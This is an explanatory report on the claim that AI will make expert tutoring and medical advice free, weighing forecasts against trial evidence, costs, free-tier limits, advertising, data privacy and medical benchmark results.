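# Free expert-level AI in education and healthcare: the arguments and the evidence so far

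## The claim that AI will make expert teaching and medical advice free

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are general-purpose chatbots built on LLMs. They weren't designed specifically for teaching or medicine, but people use them for both. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Developers also use LLMs to build AI tutors, which usually give hints and ask questions before giving answers. Some people in technology and philanthropy predict that such products will soon give everyone, free or nearly free, the teaching and medical advice that only a few can now get.

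Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, made the best-known version of the forecast in February 2025 on the American television programme *The Tonight Show*. He told the host that intelligence is rare today, in the way that a great doctor or a great teacher is rare. "With AI, over the next decade, that will become free, commonplace," he said, citing "great medical advice, great tutoring", according to the transcript with Grabien's *Bill Gates*. He compared this to computing, which used to be expensive and "basically became free". Becker's Hospital Review covered his remarks in *AI will end scarcity of medical expertise, Bill Gates says*. By 2026, GeekWire reported, personalised learning with AI had become the biggest focus of the foundation's spending on education. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health, agriculture and education* (Bishop,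 2026) reported that in September of that year the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers.

Sal Khan made the promise about education two years before Gates. Khan founded Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers online lessons and exercises. In a 2023 TED talk, he spoke of "giving every student on the planet an artificially intelligent but amazing personal tutor" (transcript by Singju Post), and he demonstrated Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. In June 2023, Singh (2023) reported in *AI tutor, AI doctor for all?* that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, hoped all eight billion people on earth would have an AI tutor and an AI doctor. In TechRadar's account, he wanted people to have both "in their pocket".

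Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a September 2024 essay that children would have virtual tutors in any subject and any language, and that "we can imagine similar ideas for better healthcare" (excerpted in *Sam Altman's The Intelligence Age*, 2024). In a later essay, *Three Observations*, he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, a line that Willison (2025) picked out that February. He also looked forward to a 2035 in which everyone has access to "unlimited genius". A few months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the cost of intelligence should eventually come close to the cost of electricity.

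Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, is more guarded. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI". He was thinking more of vaccines, cures and the logistics of delivering them than of advice, and he warned that success would take a huge effort by philanthropists and governments.

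These are forecasts, and most of the forecasters sell the product. The shortage they describe is real, though, and better documented than the remedy.

### The shortage of doctors and tutors

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, while the mostly rich countries of the OECD average 3.9. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures as background to a trial in Kenya. Because doctors are scarce, clinical officers do much of the everyday medical work there. They hold a three-year diploma and diagnose and treat patients without a doctor present, often with no senior colleague to ask. *Horizon 1000* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a joint project with the Gates Foundation, puts sub-Saharan Africa's shortfall at about 5.6 million health workers.

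Agweyu and colleagues also cite the finding that 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. This partly supports Gates's argument, since an LLM might give better advice when decisions are made. But the figure doesn't show how much of the failure in care came from poor judgement and how much from missing tests, drugs and staff, which no chatbot can provide.

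The shortage is milder in rich countries. OpenAI describes American users who live far from care, need it when clinics are closed or find the system hard to navigate. Most health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and users in underserved rural areas send nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week. In the company's survey, three in five American adults said they had recently used AI to understand symptoms, prepare for a visit or make sense of a clinician's instructions.

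In education, adults' attention is scarce. A good tutor finds the mistake a pupil is making, explains the missed step and chooses the next problem to suit. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that high-dosage tutoring, meaning frequent sessions over many months, often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year, and that districts trying to expand it struggle to find staff and to keep the sessions true to the original design. Most American schools use small remedial groups instead, which are cheap but cannot respond to each child.

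Researchers measure the learning gains from tutoring in standard deviations (SD), a unit that describes how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose that pupils in a district average 500 points on a mathematics test, that the SD is 100, and that the scores follow the usual bell curve. A pupil with 500 points scores higher than half of the others. A gain of 0.1 SD would take her to 510 points, above about 54 per cent of pupils. A gain of 0.3 SD would take her to 530, above about 62 per cent, and a gain of 2 SD would take her to 700, above about 98 per cent.

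In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor did two standard deviations better than pupils in an ordinary class. This became known as "two sigma", after the Greek letter that statisticians use for the standard deviation. Bloom said that no society could afford a tutor for every child, and asked whether anyone could find a way of teaching whole classes that worked as well. His figure became a target for people developing cheaper substitutes for tutors. Khan adopted it too, and Khan Academy's *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk* presents AI as the way to give everyone Bloom's tutoring at an affordable cost.

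Later researchers have not found effects of that size. Oreopoulos and Low, drawing on reviews that pool randomised evaluations, put the average effect of tutoring programmes at roughly 0.3 SD, with a third of an SD or more from the best one-to-one programmes. The design of Bloom's studies explains part of the gap. His figure came from experiments by two of his doctoral students, which ran for about three weeks and ended with tests on the units the children had just studied. The tutored children also followed "mastery learning", in which a pupil takes further tests and corrective work until she has a unit right. Classes that had mastery learning without personal tutors gained about one SD. The programmes in the modern reviews run in ordinary schools with tutors of uneven skill, and evaluators often use broad standardised tests. These tests cover much that the tutoring did not, so the same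 amount of learning raises scores less.

Even so, 0.3 SD is among the largest effects of anything schools do. Computer-assisted learning, older practice software that adapts the pace and order of exercises but gives only prewritten feedback, generally raises mathematics scores by 0.05 to 0.20 SD. An AI tutor that matched a typical human tutor would be a remarkable success, though its effect would be far smaller than the figure Khan based his case on.

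### What "free" and "expert-level" can mean

A service is free in one sense when the company that runs it charges users nothing and bears the cost. OpenAI, for example, offers its GPT-5.5 Instant model to everyone with a free ChatGPT account, within usage limits that the company sets and can change.

In another, a government, school district or donor pays. Pupils in the Tennessee schools that Oreopoulos and Low studied used Khanmigo for free, in a programme that cost roughly $15 per pupil per year. Under Horizon 1000, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation promised $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, aiming to reach 1,000 African clinics by 2028. That averages $50,000 a clinic, not all of it in cash. Altman has suggested a much bigger version, a "compute budget" that would let everyone on earth use a lot of AI.

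Finally, a model can be open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the numbers that make up the finished system and anyone may download and run it. Users then pay no fee for each question, but somebody still needs a machine, electricity and the skill to set it up. The machine can be modest. In November 2026, Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight Chinese model, on a laptop.

Khanmigo, for its part, first reached individual families by subscription, and in the United States. "Every student on the planet" described an ambition.

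"Expert-level" is just as ambiguous, because it can refer to results on tests or results in practice. In a test by OpenAI, physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. In practice, a patient may forget to mention a symptom, a health worker may ignore the AI's advice, and time may be short. The median consultation in the Kenyan clinics studied by Agweyu and colleagues lasted 11 minutes. Similarly, in teaching, explaining fractions well is different from getting a reluctant twelve-year-old to admit what she does not understand about them. Success on tests makes success in practice more likely but does not establish it.

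### How a trial can test the claim

Researchers usually test such tools with a randomised controlled trial, in which they assign people by chance either to get the tool or to go without. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to use a tool are unusual. Oreopoulos and Low mention what a researcher named Holt called the "5 percent problem", which is that the best results for learning software often come from a small minority of heavy users, who might well have done better than their classmates anyway.

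Researchers often randomise groups, or clusters, instead of individuals. Agweyu and colleagues tested LLM-based clinical decision support, software that checks or advises a health worker during care, in 16 Kenyan facilities. They enrolled 9,691 patients but randomised the 103 clinical officers who treated them, assigning 52 to work with the LLM and 51 without it. If they had randomised patients instead, an officer could have remembered the LLM's advice about one patient and used it for another who was meant to be treated without it. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial provides less information than one of the same size that assigned each patient separately.

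Not everyone who gets a tool uses it. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone offered the tool, users or not. If the tool does nothing for people who leave it alone, the arithmetic is simple:

intention-to-treat effect = share who use it × average effect on those who do

If half the pupils in a school use an AI tutor and gain 0.3 SD each, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.15 SD. A district that buys the tutor for everyone should expect that average gain, even if the vendor reports larger gains among keen users. Partial use also lowers the average effect, which is why Oreopoulos and Low estimate 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year for pupils assigned to Khanmigo and 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation.

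Every such estimate has a margin of error, which researchers report as a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. When the range includes zero, researchers cannot tell whether there was a benefit, which is a weaker result than showing there was none. Rare outcomes widen the range. About two in every hundred patients in the Kenyan trial suffered what its experts counted as treatment failure within 14 days, so even a study of nearly ten thousand people could miss a modest improvement.

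For education, whether pupils can use the AI during the test matters more than all of these choices. Unaided tests show what pupils have learned, while aided tests show what they can do with the tool, and the two results can move in opposite directions. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version limited to tutor-like guidance avoided this harm.

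In healthcare, by contrast, a patient deciding whether chest pain can wait until Monday needs the right decision, and it hardly matters whether she could have reached it without AI. For the clinician who treats her, performance matters both with AI and without it.

### The argument in seven premises

Gates's sentence is short, but a good deal has to be true before free advice turns into healthier and better-educated people.

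1. Expertise is scarce, and the scarcity does harm. Few people dispute the first half. The second would weaken if health and learning stayed poor in places where doctors and teachers are plentiful, or if patients were dying mainly for want of drugs and money.

2. AI matches the experts. Serious errors in blind comparisons with professionals would count against this, and so would a sharp drop in quality for languages, diseases or curricula that the training text covers thinly.

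3. An answer costs almost nothing. Here the evidence is a bill, and the bill must include the phone, the connection and the staff time as well as the computing. If only the weaker models were cheap, premises 2 and 3 could each be true of some system and never of the same one.

4. People can get the AI and will use it. Coverage maps and price surveys test the first part. Usage logs test the second, and the history of learning software gives grounds for worry: the median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year.

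5. Using it leads to learning, or to right decisions. The damaging result would be a good trial in which people used the tool as intended and then scored no better on unaided tests, or made no better choices about their care, than people without it.

6. Dependence does not undo the gain. A pupil may never acquire a skill because the machine exercises it for her, and a doctor may lose one he already had, which is called deskilling. Either would show up as worse unaided performance among people who had used the tool than among those who never had it.

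7. Schools and clinics can act on the advice. Correct advice to see a specialist is worth little where there is none within a day's travel, and a precise diagnosis of a pupil's trouble with fractions does nothing if no one has time to reteach them. If accurate advice improved results in well-equipped places and nowhere else, this premise would be the culprit.

The price trends that Altman cites are relevant to premise 3, and OpenAI's comparison with physicians is relevant to premise 2. Someone can accept both and still reject the conclusion. The premises can also be partly true. A tool that costs $15 a pupil and raises scores slightly may be an excellent purchase for a school district without being a great tutor for every child.

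### Who doubts it

Researchers and the forecasters themselves have raised doubts about accuracy. Agweyu and colleagues point out that most of the text used to train today's models comes from rich countries' health systems, so the advice may not suit the diseases, record-keeping and supplies of a clinic in Nairobi. They also list invented content and bias among the risks. Gates called worries about AI's errors "understandable and valid" in a 2023 blog post, according to Business Today's *'Age of free intelligence is arriving fast'* (2025). Windows Central quotes Altman as saying that ChatGPT is usually a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world, but that he is unwilling to trust his "medical fate to ChatGPT with no human doctor in the loop".

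That reservation does not fit easily with another of Altman's remarks. He once listed "AI medical advisors for people who can't afford care" among the coming benefits of AI, and Futurism's *Universally Bad Healthcare* derided the idea as medical advice from a machine for people too poor for the real thing. A chatbot alone may be a poor substitute for a good doctor, but many of these people would otherwise see nobody. For them, even a flawed adviser could be an improvement, provided that its mistakes do not keep them away from care they could have reached. The critics' deeper fear is that the cheap service will become a permanent second tier and a reason never to build a proper one.

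Schools worried from the start that students would become dependent on AI. Khan opened his TED talk with headlines from early 2023 predicting that students would use ChatGPT to cheat and would learn nothing. He argued that the right guardrails could prevent this, so Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues supports both the concern about dependence and the use of guardrails, at least for one group of students over a short period.

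People who are enthusiastic about AI often also doubt that access to it will be equal. The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) warns that, "left to the market", the richest people in the world will have AI designed by and for them. Gates writes there that the technology could be "a great equalizer—or widen the gap". Altman concedes in *Three Observations* that technology does not seem to bring about greater equality by itself. Amodei worries that the people least able to make good decisions may refuse the AI tools that would help them make better ones. Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that when schools offer an educational resource to whoever signs up, advantaged families claim most of it.

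The money spent on AI could also be spent on other things. Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, told Bishop that he expects its $1 billion for AI to grow, but that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2025, roughly 200,000 more than in 2024 and the first yearly rise this century. GeekWire reported that Bill Gates attributed the rise to cuts in aid from rich countries.

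## What an AI answer costs and who pays when it is free

The computing behind a single AI answer costs very little. A developer spends a great deal to train a model before anyone can use it, but does so only once. The trained model then writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a small amount of computing. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training, and each answer then takes a tenth of a cent of computing. The training costs ten cents per answer if the model gives ten billion answers, and a tenth of a cent per answer if it gives a trillion. In both cases the next answer adds only a tenth of a cent, whereas a human tutor's thousandth hour costs as much as the first.

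AI developers charge other companies for each token their models read or write. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens (the text a user sends), according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. At the new price, processing a 750-word account of someone's symptoms costs a fiftieth of a cent. The reply costs extra, usually at a higher rate per token.

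The price of AI of a given quality has fallen quickly. The investment firm a16z calculated in 2024 that the cheapest model to match GPT-3's score on a general knowledge test cost $0.06 per million tokens, against $60 for GPT-3 three years earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at six tests and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the score. Altman's figure of tenfold a year is at the low end of that range. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI is less sure that they will last.

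The best AI answers remain expensive, even as answers of last year's quality become cheap. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on hard tests has come from using more expensive models. Many of these models reason at length before they reply, and the customer pays for that reasoning too.

### Two measured bills, and what they leave out

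Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of the LLM in their Kenyan trial at $0.04 per patient, which they calculated by multiplying the average number of tokens per consultation by the price of a token. For the 4,693 patients they analysed in the LLM group, that comes to about $190.

Other costs are much larger. The clinics' software supplier had to build the LLM into the electronic records system, and somebody had to write and test its instructions. Outside parties can rent a demonstration copy of the whole system for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month in hosting. That $500 would pay for the model's advice on 12,500 patients. The median consultation was also slightly longer with the LLM, by a minute at most. If a clinical officer earned $4 an hour, a minute of her time would cost nearly seven cents, more than the model's advice on one patient. A clinic would also need computers, a reliable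 connection, staff training and someone to check the advice.

Savings elsewhere may offset this cost. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient in the LLM group, which is more than the model cost. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and the confidence interval runs from $0.04 to $0.25, so at the lower end the saving only just covers the tokens. They also warn that including the total cost of owning the system may change the result.

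In their Tennessee trial, Oreopoulos and Low count the licence for Khan Academy with Khanmigo, about $15 per pupil per year, as the only added cost. That is fair for the district they studied, which already ran daily remedial sessions with one adult for every four to eight pupils. A district without such sessions would also have to pay staff to run them. If staff were paid an illustrative $30 an hour, half-hour sessions for a group of six on 150 days would cost $375 per pupil, 25 times the licence fee. The trial doesn't show what that district would get for the money, because the comparison pupils also attended remedial sessions.

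### The price of a learning gain

With those limits in mind, it is possible to work out what a gain costs. Take $15 per pupil and a gain of 0.07 SD a year, the middle of Oreopoulos and Low's range:

$15 ÷ 0.07 × 0.1 ≈ $21 for each 0.1 SD

For human tutoring, take an illustrative $3,000 per pupil and a gain of 0.3 SD:

$3,000 ÷ 0.3 × 0.1 = $1,000 for each 0.1 SD

The software looks nearly fifty times cheaper, but neither cost figure is exact. Human tutoring costs $750 per 0.1 SD if it raises scores by 0.4 SD and $1,500 if it raises them by 0.2. The software's figure is even less certain. The trial's estimated gain over the two years combined was 0.062 SD per school year, with a margin of error running from roughly zero to 0.13. At the top of that range, 0.1 SD costs about $11. At the bottom, the software has essentially no effect, so spending more on it wouldn't produce that gain.

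Even if the $21 figure is right, it covers adaptive exercises, supervised time to do them and an AI tutor. Pupils' gains were about what earlier research on Khan Academy without AI would predict. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable effect of the AI tutor on achievement, although their design can't rule one out. The $21 figure is therefore better evidence for cheap, structured practice than for cheap tutoring.

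A school cannot match a tutor's effect on one pupil by buying her more licences. The $3,000 that pays for one pupil's tutoring would buy licences for 200 pupils and might raise each one's score by 0.07 SD, which could well be the better use of the money. But a pupil who is far behind can use only one licence at a time and has limited hours to practise, so the other 199 would not help her.

Waiting may not solve this either. In the second year of the trial, pupils new to the programme gained 0.22 SD, while those in their second year gained 0.09. These figures come from a small and unusual group, because pupils who had caught up left the remedial sessions, so the drop may reflect who stayed, or chance. Still, they don't support the idea that ten years at 0.07 SD would add up to 0.7.

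### The price of avoiding a treatment failure

The same calculation for the Kenyan clinics uses the trial's best estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The model's advice on 1,000 patients costs $40, so each failure avoided would cost $8. A treatment failure could be anything from a return visit with the same symptoms to a death.

If the benefit is real, it is good value, even with other costs included. Three months of the demonstration system at the top hosting rate, plus the set-up fee, would add about $0.47 per patient in the LLM group. That would bring the cost per failure avoided to roughly $100, which includes the records system as well as the AI.

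The low price makes the risk easier to accept, but the benefit may not be real. The interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more. At the favourable end, each avoided failure costs about $3. At the other end, the clinic pays $40 and gets one extra failure.

### What free and paid users get

By July 2026 more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). If each of them cost as little as a patient in the Kenyan trial, the bill would still be $12 million a week, or more than $600 million a year. The real figure may be far lower, since models have become cheaper. Subscribers pay part of the bill and get better models. The comparison below uses the terms in late 2026, taken from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* and Google's *Get more out of Gemini*.

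| Plan | Model | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | GPT-6 Luna | Unlimited everyday text chats; separate limits on file uploads, images, voice and data analysis |
| ChatGPT Plus and Pro | GPT-6 Sol; Pro also has GPT-6 Astra | Higher than Free; Pro costs $100 to $500 a month |
| Gemini, free | Google selects the model automatically | Basic allowance |
| Google AI Plus, $4.99 a month | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Twice the free allowance |
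| Google AI Pro, $19.99 a month | Gemini 4 Neon | Four times the free allowance |
| Google AI Ultra, from $99.99 a month | Gemini 4 Carbon | Five or twenty times the Pro allowance |

Free ChatGPT accounts no longer use GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that OpenAI compared with physicians. By August they had only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, as Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported. Free users probably didn't lose by the change, because OpenAI says that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model for health, was for paying users, so free users get worse advice than people who pay, though better advice than they got a year ago.

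Limits on uploads may matter more to pupils and patients than they seem to, because a photograph of a worksheet or a lab report counts as an upload. Limits on the length of material matter too. In April 2026 Google let free users work with 32,000 tokens at a time, roughly 24,000 words, while Pro subscribers had a million tokens. The free limit is plenty for a homework question, but a long medical file could exceed it.

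### Advertising and data

Advertisers pay for some of the free use. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026 and shows them only to people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. It chooses them partly by the subject of the conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, by past chats. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers cannot see conversations or influence answers. Free users can turn the advertisements off, but then get fewer messages and lose some tools.

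OpenAI shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, and none near conversations about personal health. These rules are sensible, but they depend on software correctly identifying children and health conversations. They also mean that the two uses central to Gates's promise bring in little advertising money. Ads shown to adults asking about other things, along with subscriptions and investors, help pay for answers about a child's algebra or a patient's chest pain. The rules may not be settled. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) lists four changes to them between March and August, the latest of which allowed some health advertisers, though not in health conversations.

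Users also give AI companies their data. OpenAI trains its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), from the critical blog The AI Downside. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's policy that it does not train on data from its products for universities, teachers and healthcare organisations unless they opt in. A pupil using a school's account therefore has more protection than one using a personal account. Google makes a similar distinction for developers. It uses data that passes through its free developer service to improve its products, so a volunteer who builds a free tutoring app on it may be giving Google pupils' questions.

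The stakes are higher with medical records, which American users have been able to connect to ChatGPT since July 2026. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, binds healthcare providers and insurers but not a company like OpenAI in this role, as a privacy lawyer explained in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) reposted critics' warning at the launch that only OpenAI's own terms would protect the records and that the company could change those terms at any time.

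In July OpenAI promised not to train its models on the health records that users connected to ChatGPT, or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, still rules out training on the records but allows it on conversations that refer to them if the user's settings permit. In September the company had also changed the default for new users so that ChatGPT draws on their records without asking permission each time. It said that more than 70 per cent of users had already chosen this setting.

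### Will it stay free?

Companies can win customers by giving AI away. Some free offers have an end date. OpenAI gives approved laboratories at American universities up to 30 free seats for up to 12 months, and presumably hopes they will pay after that. Other offers have no end date but may still be reduced. In April free Gemini users had some access to Google's Pro model; by October the plans page, *Get more out of Gemini*, listed only the smaller Flash-Lite model for them. Google also warns that its limits may change without notice, and that it may restrict non-subscribers first when capacity is short. OpenAI plans to retire its custom GPTs, which are chatbots with saved instructions, so a teacher who has built a class tutor with one will have to move it to another format.

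The free versions have mostly improved, however. Free ChatGPT users have unlimited everyday text chats, and in October OpenAI began giving them GPT-6 a day after subscribers started getting it. Students on the free plan got interactive quizzes in August and flashcards in September. OpenAI also has a version for clinicians, open to eligible users in the United States, which can search medical research, clinical trials and drug information. As computing gets cheaper and rivals compete for the same users, at least one free chatbot will probably survive. That is enough for a family, which can switch to whichever is best, but a school or clinic that has trained its staff on one product needs a contract that guarantees continued access.

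In poorer countries the money often comes from donors. The Gates Foundation funded the Kenyan trial, and OpenAI gave Penda Health, which runs the clinics, computing credits and technical advice while it developed the tool. Penda had already chosen OpenAI's model, and OpenAI had no role in designing or analysing the trial. If such credits stopped, a clinic could probably afford the model itself. The price is four cents per patient, about 1 per cent of what the average patient in the trial spent on antibiotics. The other support would be harder to replace. Horizon 1000 promises an average of $50,000 per clinic. At the trial's price, that would pay for the model's advice on 1.25 million patients, or 34 years of use at a clinic seeing 100 patients a day, so most of the support will presumably go on other things.

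Open-weight models offer the best protection against a company changing its mind, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a health ministry has already downloaded. The ministry can also keep patients' data on its own machines. If it prefers not to run the machines, it can choose among companies that host the same model, and competition among them holds the price down. But the ministry must test and update the model, and it may have to settle for one less capable than the best on sale.

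## How expert the systems are when tested on their own

Medical licensing exams were the first common test of whether AI knows what a doctor knows. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the right answer from a list. Google's Med-PaLM passed in late 2022 with just over two-thirds of the questions right, and by 2024 the best models got more than nine in ten. The exam no longer distinguishes between the leading models. It also never tested the harder parts of the job, because the question writer has already picked out the relevant facts and included the right answer among the options.

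*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, tested AI and doctors on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case was revealed bit by bit, and the AI or doctor had to ask questions and order tests, each with a price, before naming the disease. This is more demanding than an exam question, which doesn't require deciding what to find out. Microsoft's system, running on an OpenAI model, got 80 per cent right, while a group of practising physicians averaged 20 per cent. The comparison favours the AI, because the journal prints these cases for being puzzling, a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and the physicians had to work without colleagues or reference books.

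Even test cases that are revealed in stages come from tidy written records. In a study at Oxford, models did far better when given the written cases directly than when members of the public described the cases to them.

### Conversations graded by doctors

In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which grades a model's reply to a conversation about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. AI models wrote most of the conversations. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a person or another model marks whether the reply meets it, according to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025). The score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

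Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight since lunch. A hypothetical marking scheme gives a reply 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining the warning signs of a heart attack and 5 for using plain words, and deducts 10 for suggesting that he wait and see. A reply that explains the warning signs plainly but never mentions an ambulance would get 10 points out of 20. Because good points can make up for a dangerous omission, an average score is a poor measure of how often a model makes a serious mistake. *ClinConsensus* is stricter, and requires a reply to cover enough of the important points together.

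Scores on HealthBench have risen quickly. In figures that OpenAI published with its open-weight models, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 32 per cent and o3, from 2025, scored about 60. The larger of the open-weight models scored almost 58, so a health ministry could download a model nearly as good, on this test, as the best that OpenAI had been selling a few months before.

The harder successor, HealthBench Professional, covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors were trying to make a model fail in about a third of the examples, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural frequency. For comparison, the test's creators, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), had doctors in the matching specialty answer every task, with unlimited time and access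 to the web. The table also includes two later scores, from LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* and LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*.

| Who or what answered | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.0 | LLM Stats |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | LLM Reference |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | The Decoder |
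| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | The Decoder |
| Specialist physicians | 43.7 | The Decoder |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 | The Decoder |

The top two places may be in the wrong order, because LLM Reference's figure is adjusted for length, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Length may also explain part of the physicians' low score. A specialist writing to a colleague leaves out details she thinks are obvious, but those details may earn points under the criteria. However, the test includes many examples in which doctors set out to expose a model's weaknesses, which should have favoured the physicians.

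OpenAI reports that its panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies in all, from GPT-5.5 Instant and from other physicians, and found fewer failures of several important kinds in the model's. The model was less likely to miss a red flag (a sign that someone needs urgent care) and less likely to answer without asking for context it needed, so its advantage is not only in thoroughness or good prose.

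The company that sells the model also designed these tests. Claude Opus 5.5 came top, with 58 out of 100, in the *Healthcare & Medical Index* from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. But half of the index comes from tests of general reasoning, business documents and office software, so it is more useful to a hospital choosing a system for its paperwork than to someone wondering whether to trust a diagnosis.

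HealthBench is also geographically limited because it was written in English without China's clinical guidelines in mind, and models tend to do worse in many other languages.

### A hundred patients in Boston

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Google paid for the study. AMIE ran on Google's ordinary Gemini 2.5 models with no extra medical training, only detailed instructions that guided it through the stages of a consultation.

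A hundred adults with urgent care appointments typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days beforehand. It asked them questions, summarised their answers, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient seemed at risk or badly upset, the advice could cause harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and could correct any mistakes AMIE had made. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript and a summary.

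The supervisors never stopped a chat, but they spoke up about the content of three. In one they asked more about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in another they clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Only the third was a correction, made after AMIE described a past operation as upcoming.

That is a good record, but a hundred chats can't rule out a danger that arises in one chat in fifty. Even if 3 per cent of all such chats needed stopping, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in a hundred. The practice had also screened out emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints, so AMIE's ability to recognise a real patient who needs an ambulance remains untested. That may be the most important skill for a chatbot that people use at home.

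Three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's records eight weeks later and agreed on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two patients had missed their appointments, which left 98. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of them (90 per cent). It was among the first three for 73 and in first place for 55 (56 per cent). A list that contains the right answer is useful to a doctor, who can examine the patient and order tests, but someone at home may read only the first suggestion.

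The 90 per cent figure may also be somewhat too high. The patients' doctors received AMIE's list before they made their diagnoses, and for 52 patients no diagnostic test ever confirmed the result. AMIE could therefore have influenced the diagnoses that the researchers later marked it against. It was slightly more accurate for those 52 patients than for the rest, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

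Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in whether the plans were safe and appropriate, but they found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. The doctors had more information, since they could examine patients and read both their records and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. But to make the lists of diagnoses equally long, the researchers usually had to shorten AMIE's, which hid its tendency to suggest too many possibilities. The study's 98 patients were also too few to rule out a real difference.

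Brodeur and colleagues point out that in earlier studies with actors playing patients, AMIE did better than doctors, but the doctors could communicate only by typing. When doctors could work normally, AMIE no longer did better than them.

The study had no comparison group. Every patient chatted with AMIE and then saw a doctor, so nobody can tell whether using AMIE made them healthier or got them treated sooner. The patients were also unusual, because they had to have a computer and English as their main language, and they were younger than the practice's other urgent care patients. Brodeur and colleagues present the work as a feasibility test, and it is convincing as one. It comes much closer to ordinary practice than HealthBench does, but it supports a claim about AI preparing patients for a doctor rather than replacing one.

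### Knowing mathematics and teaching it

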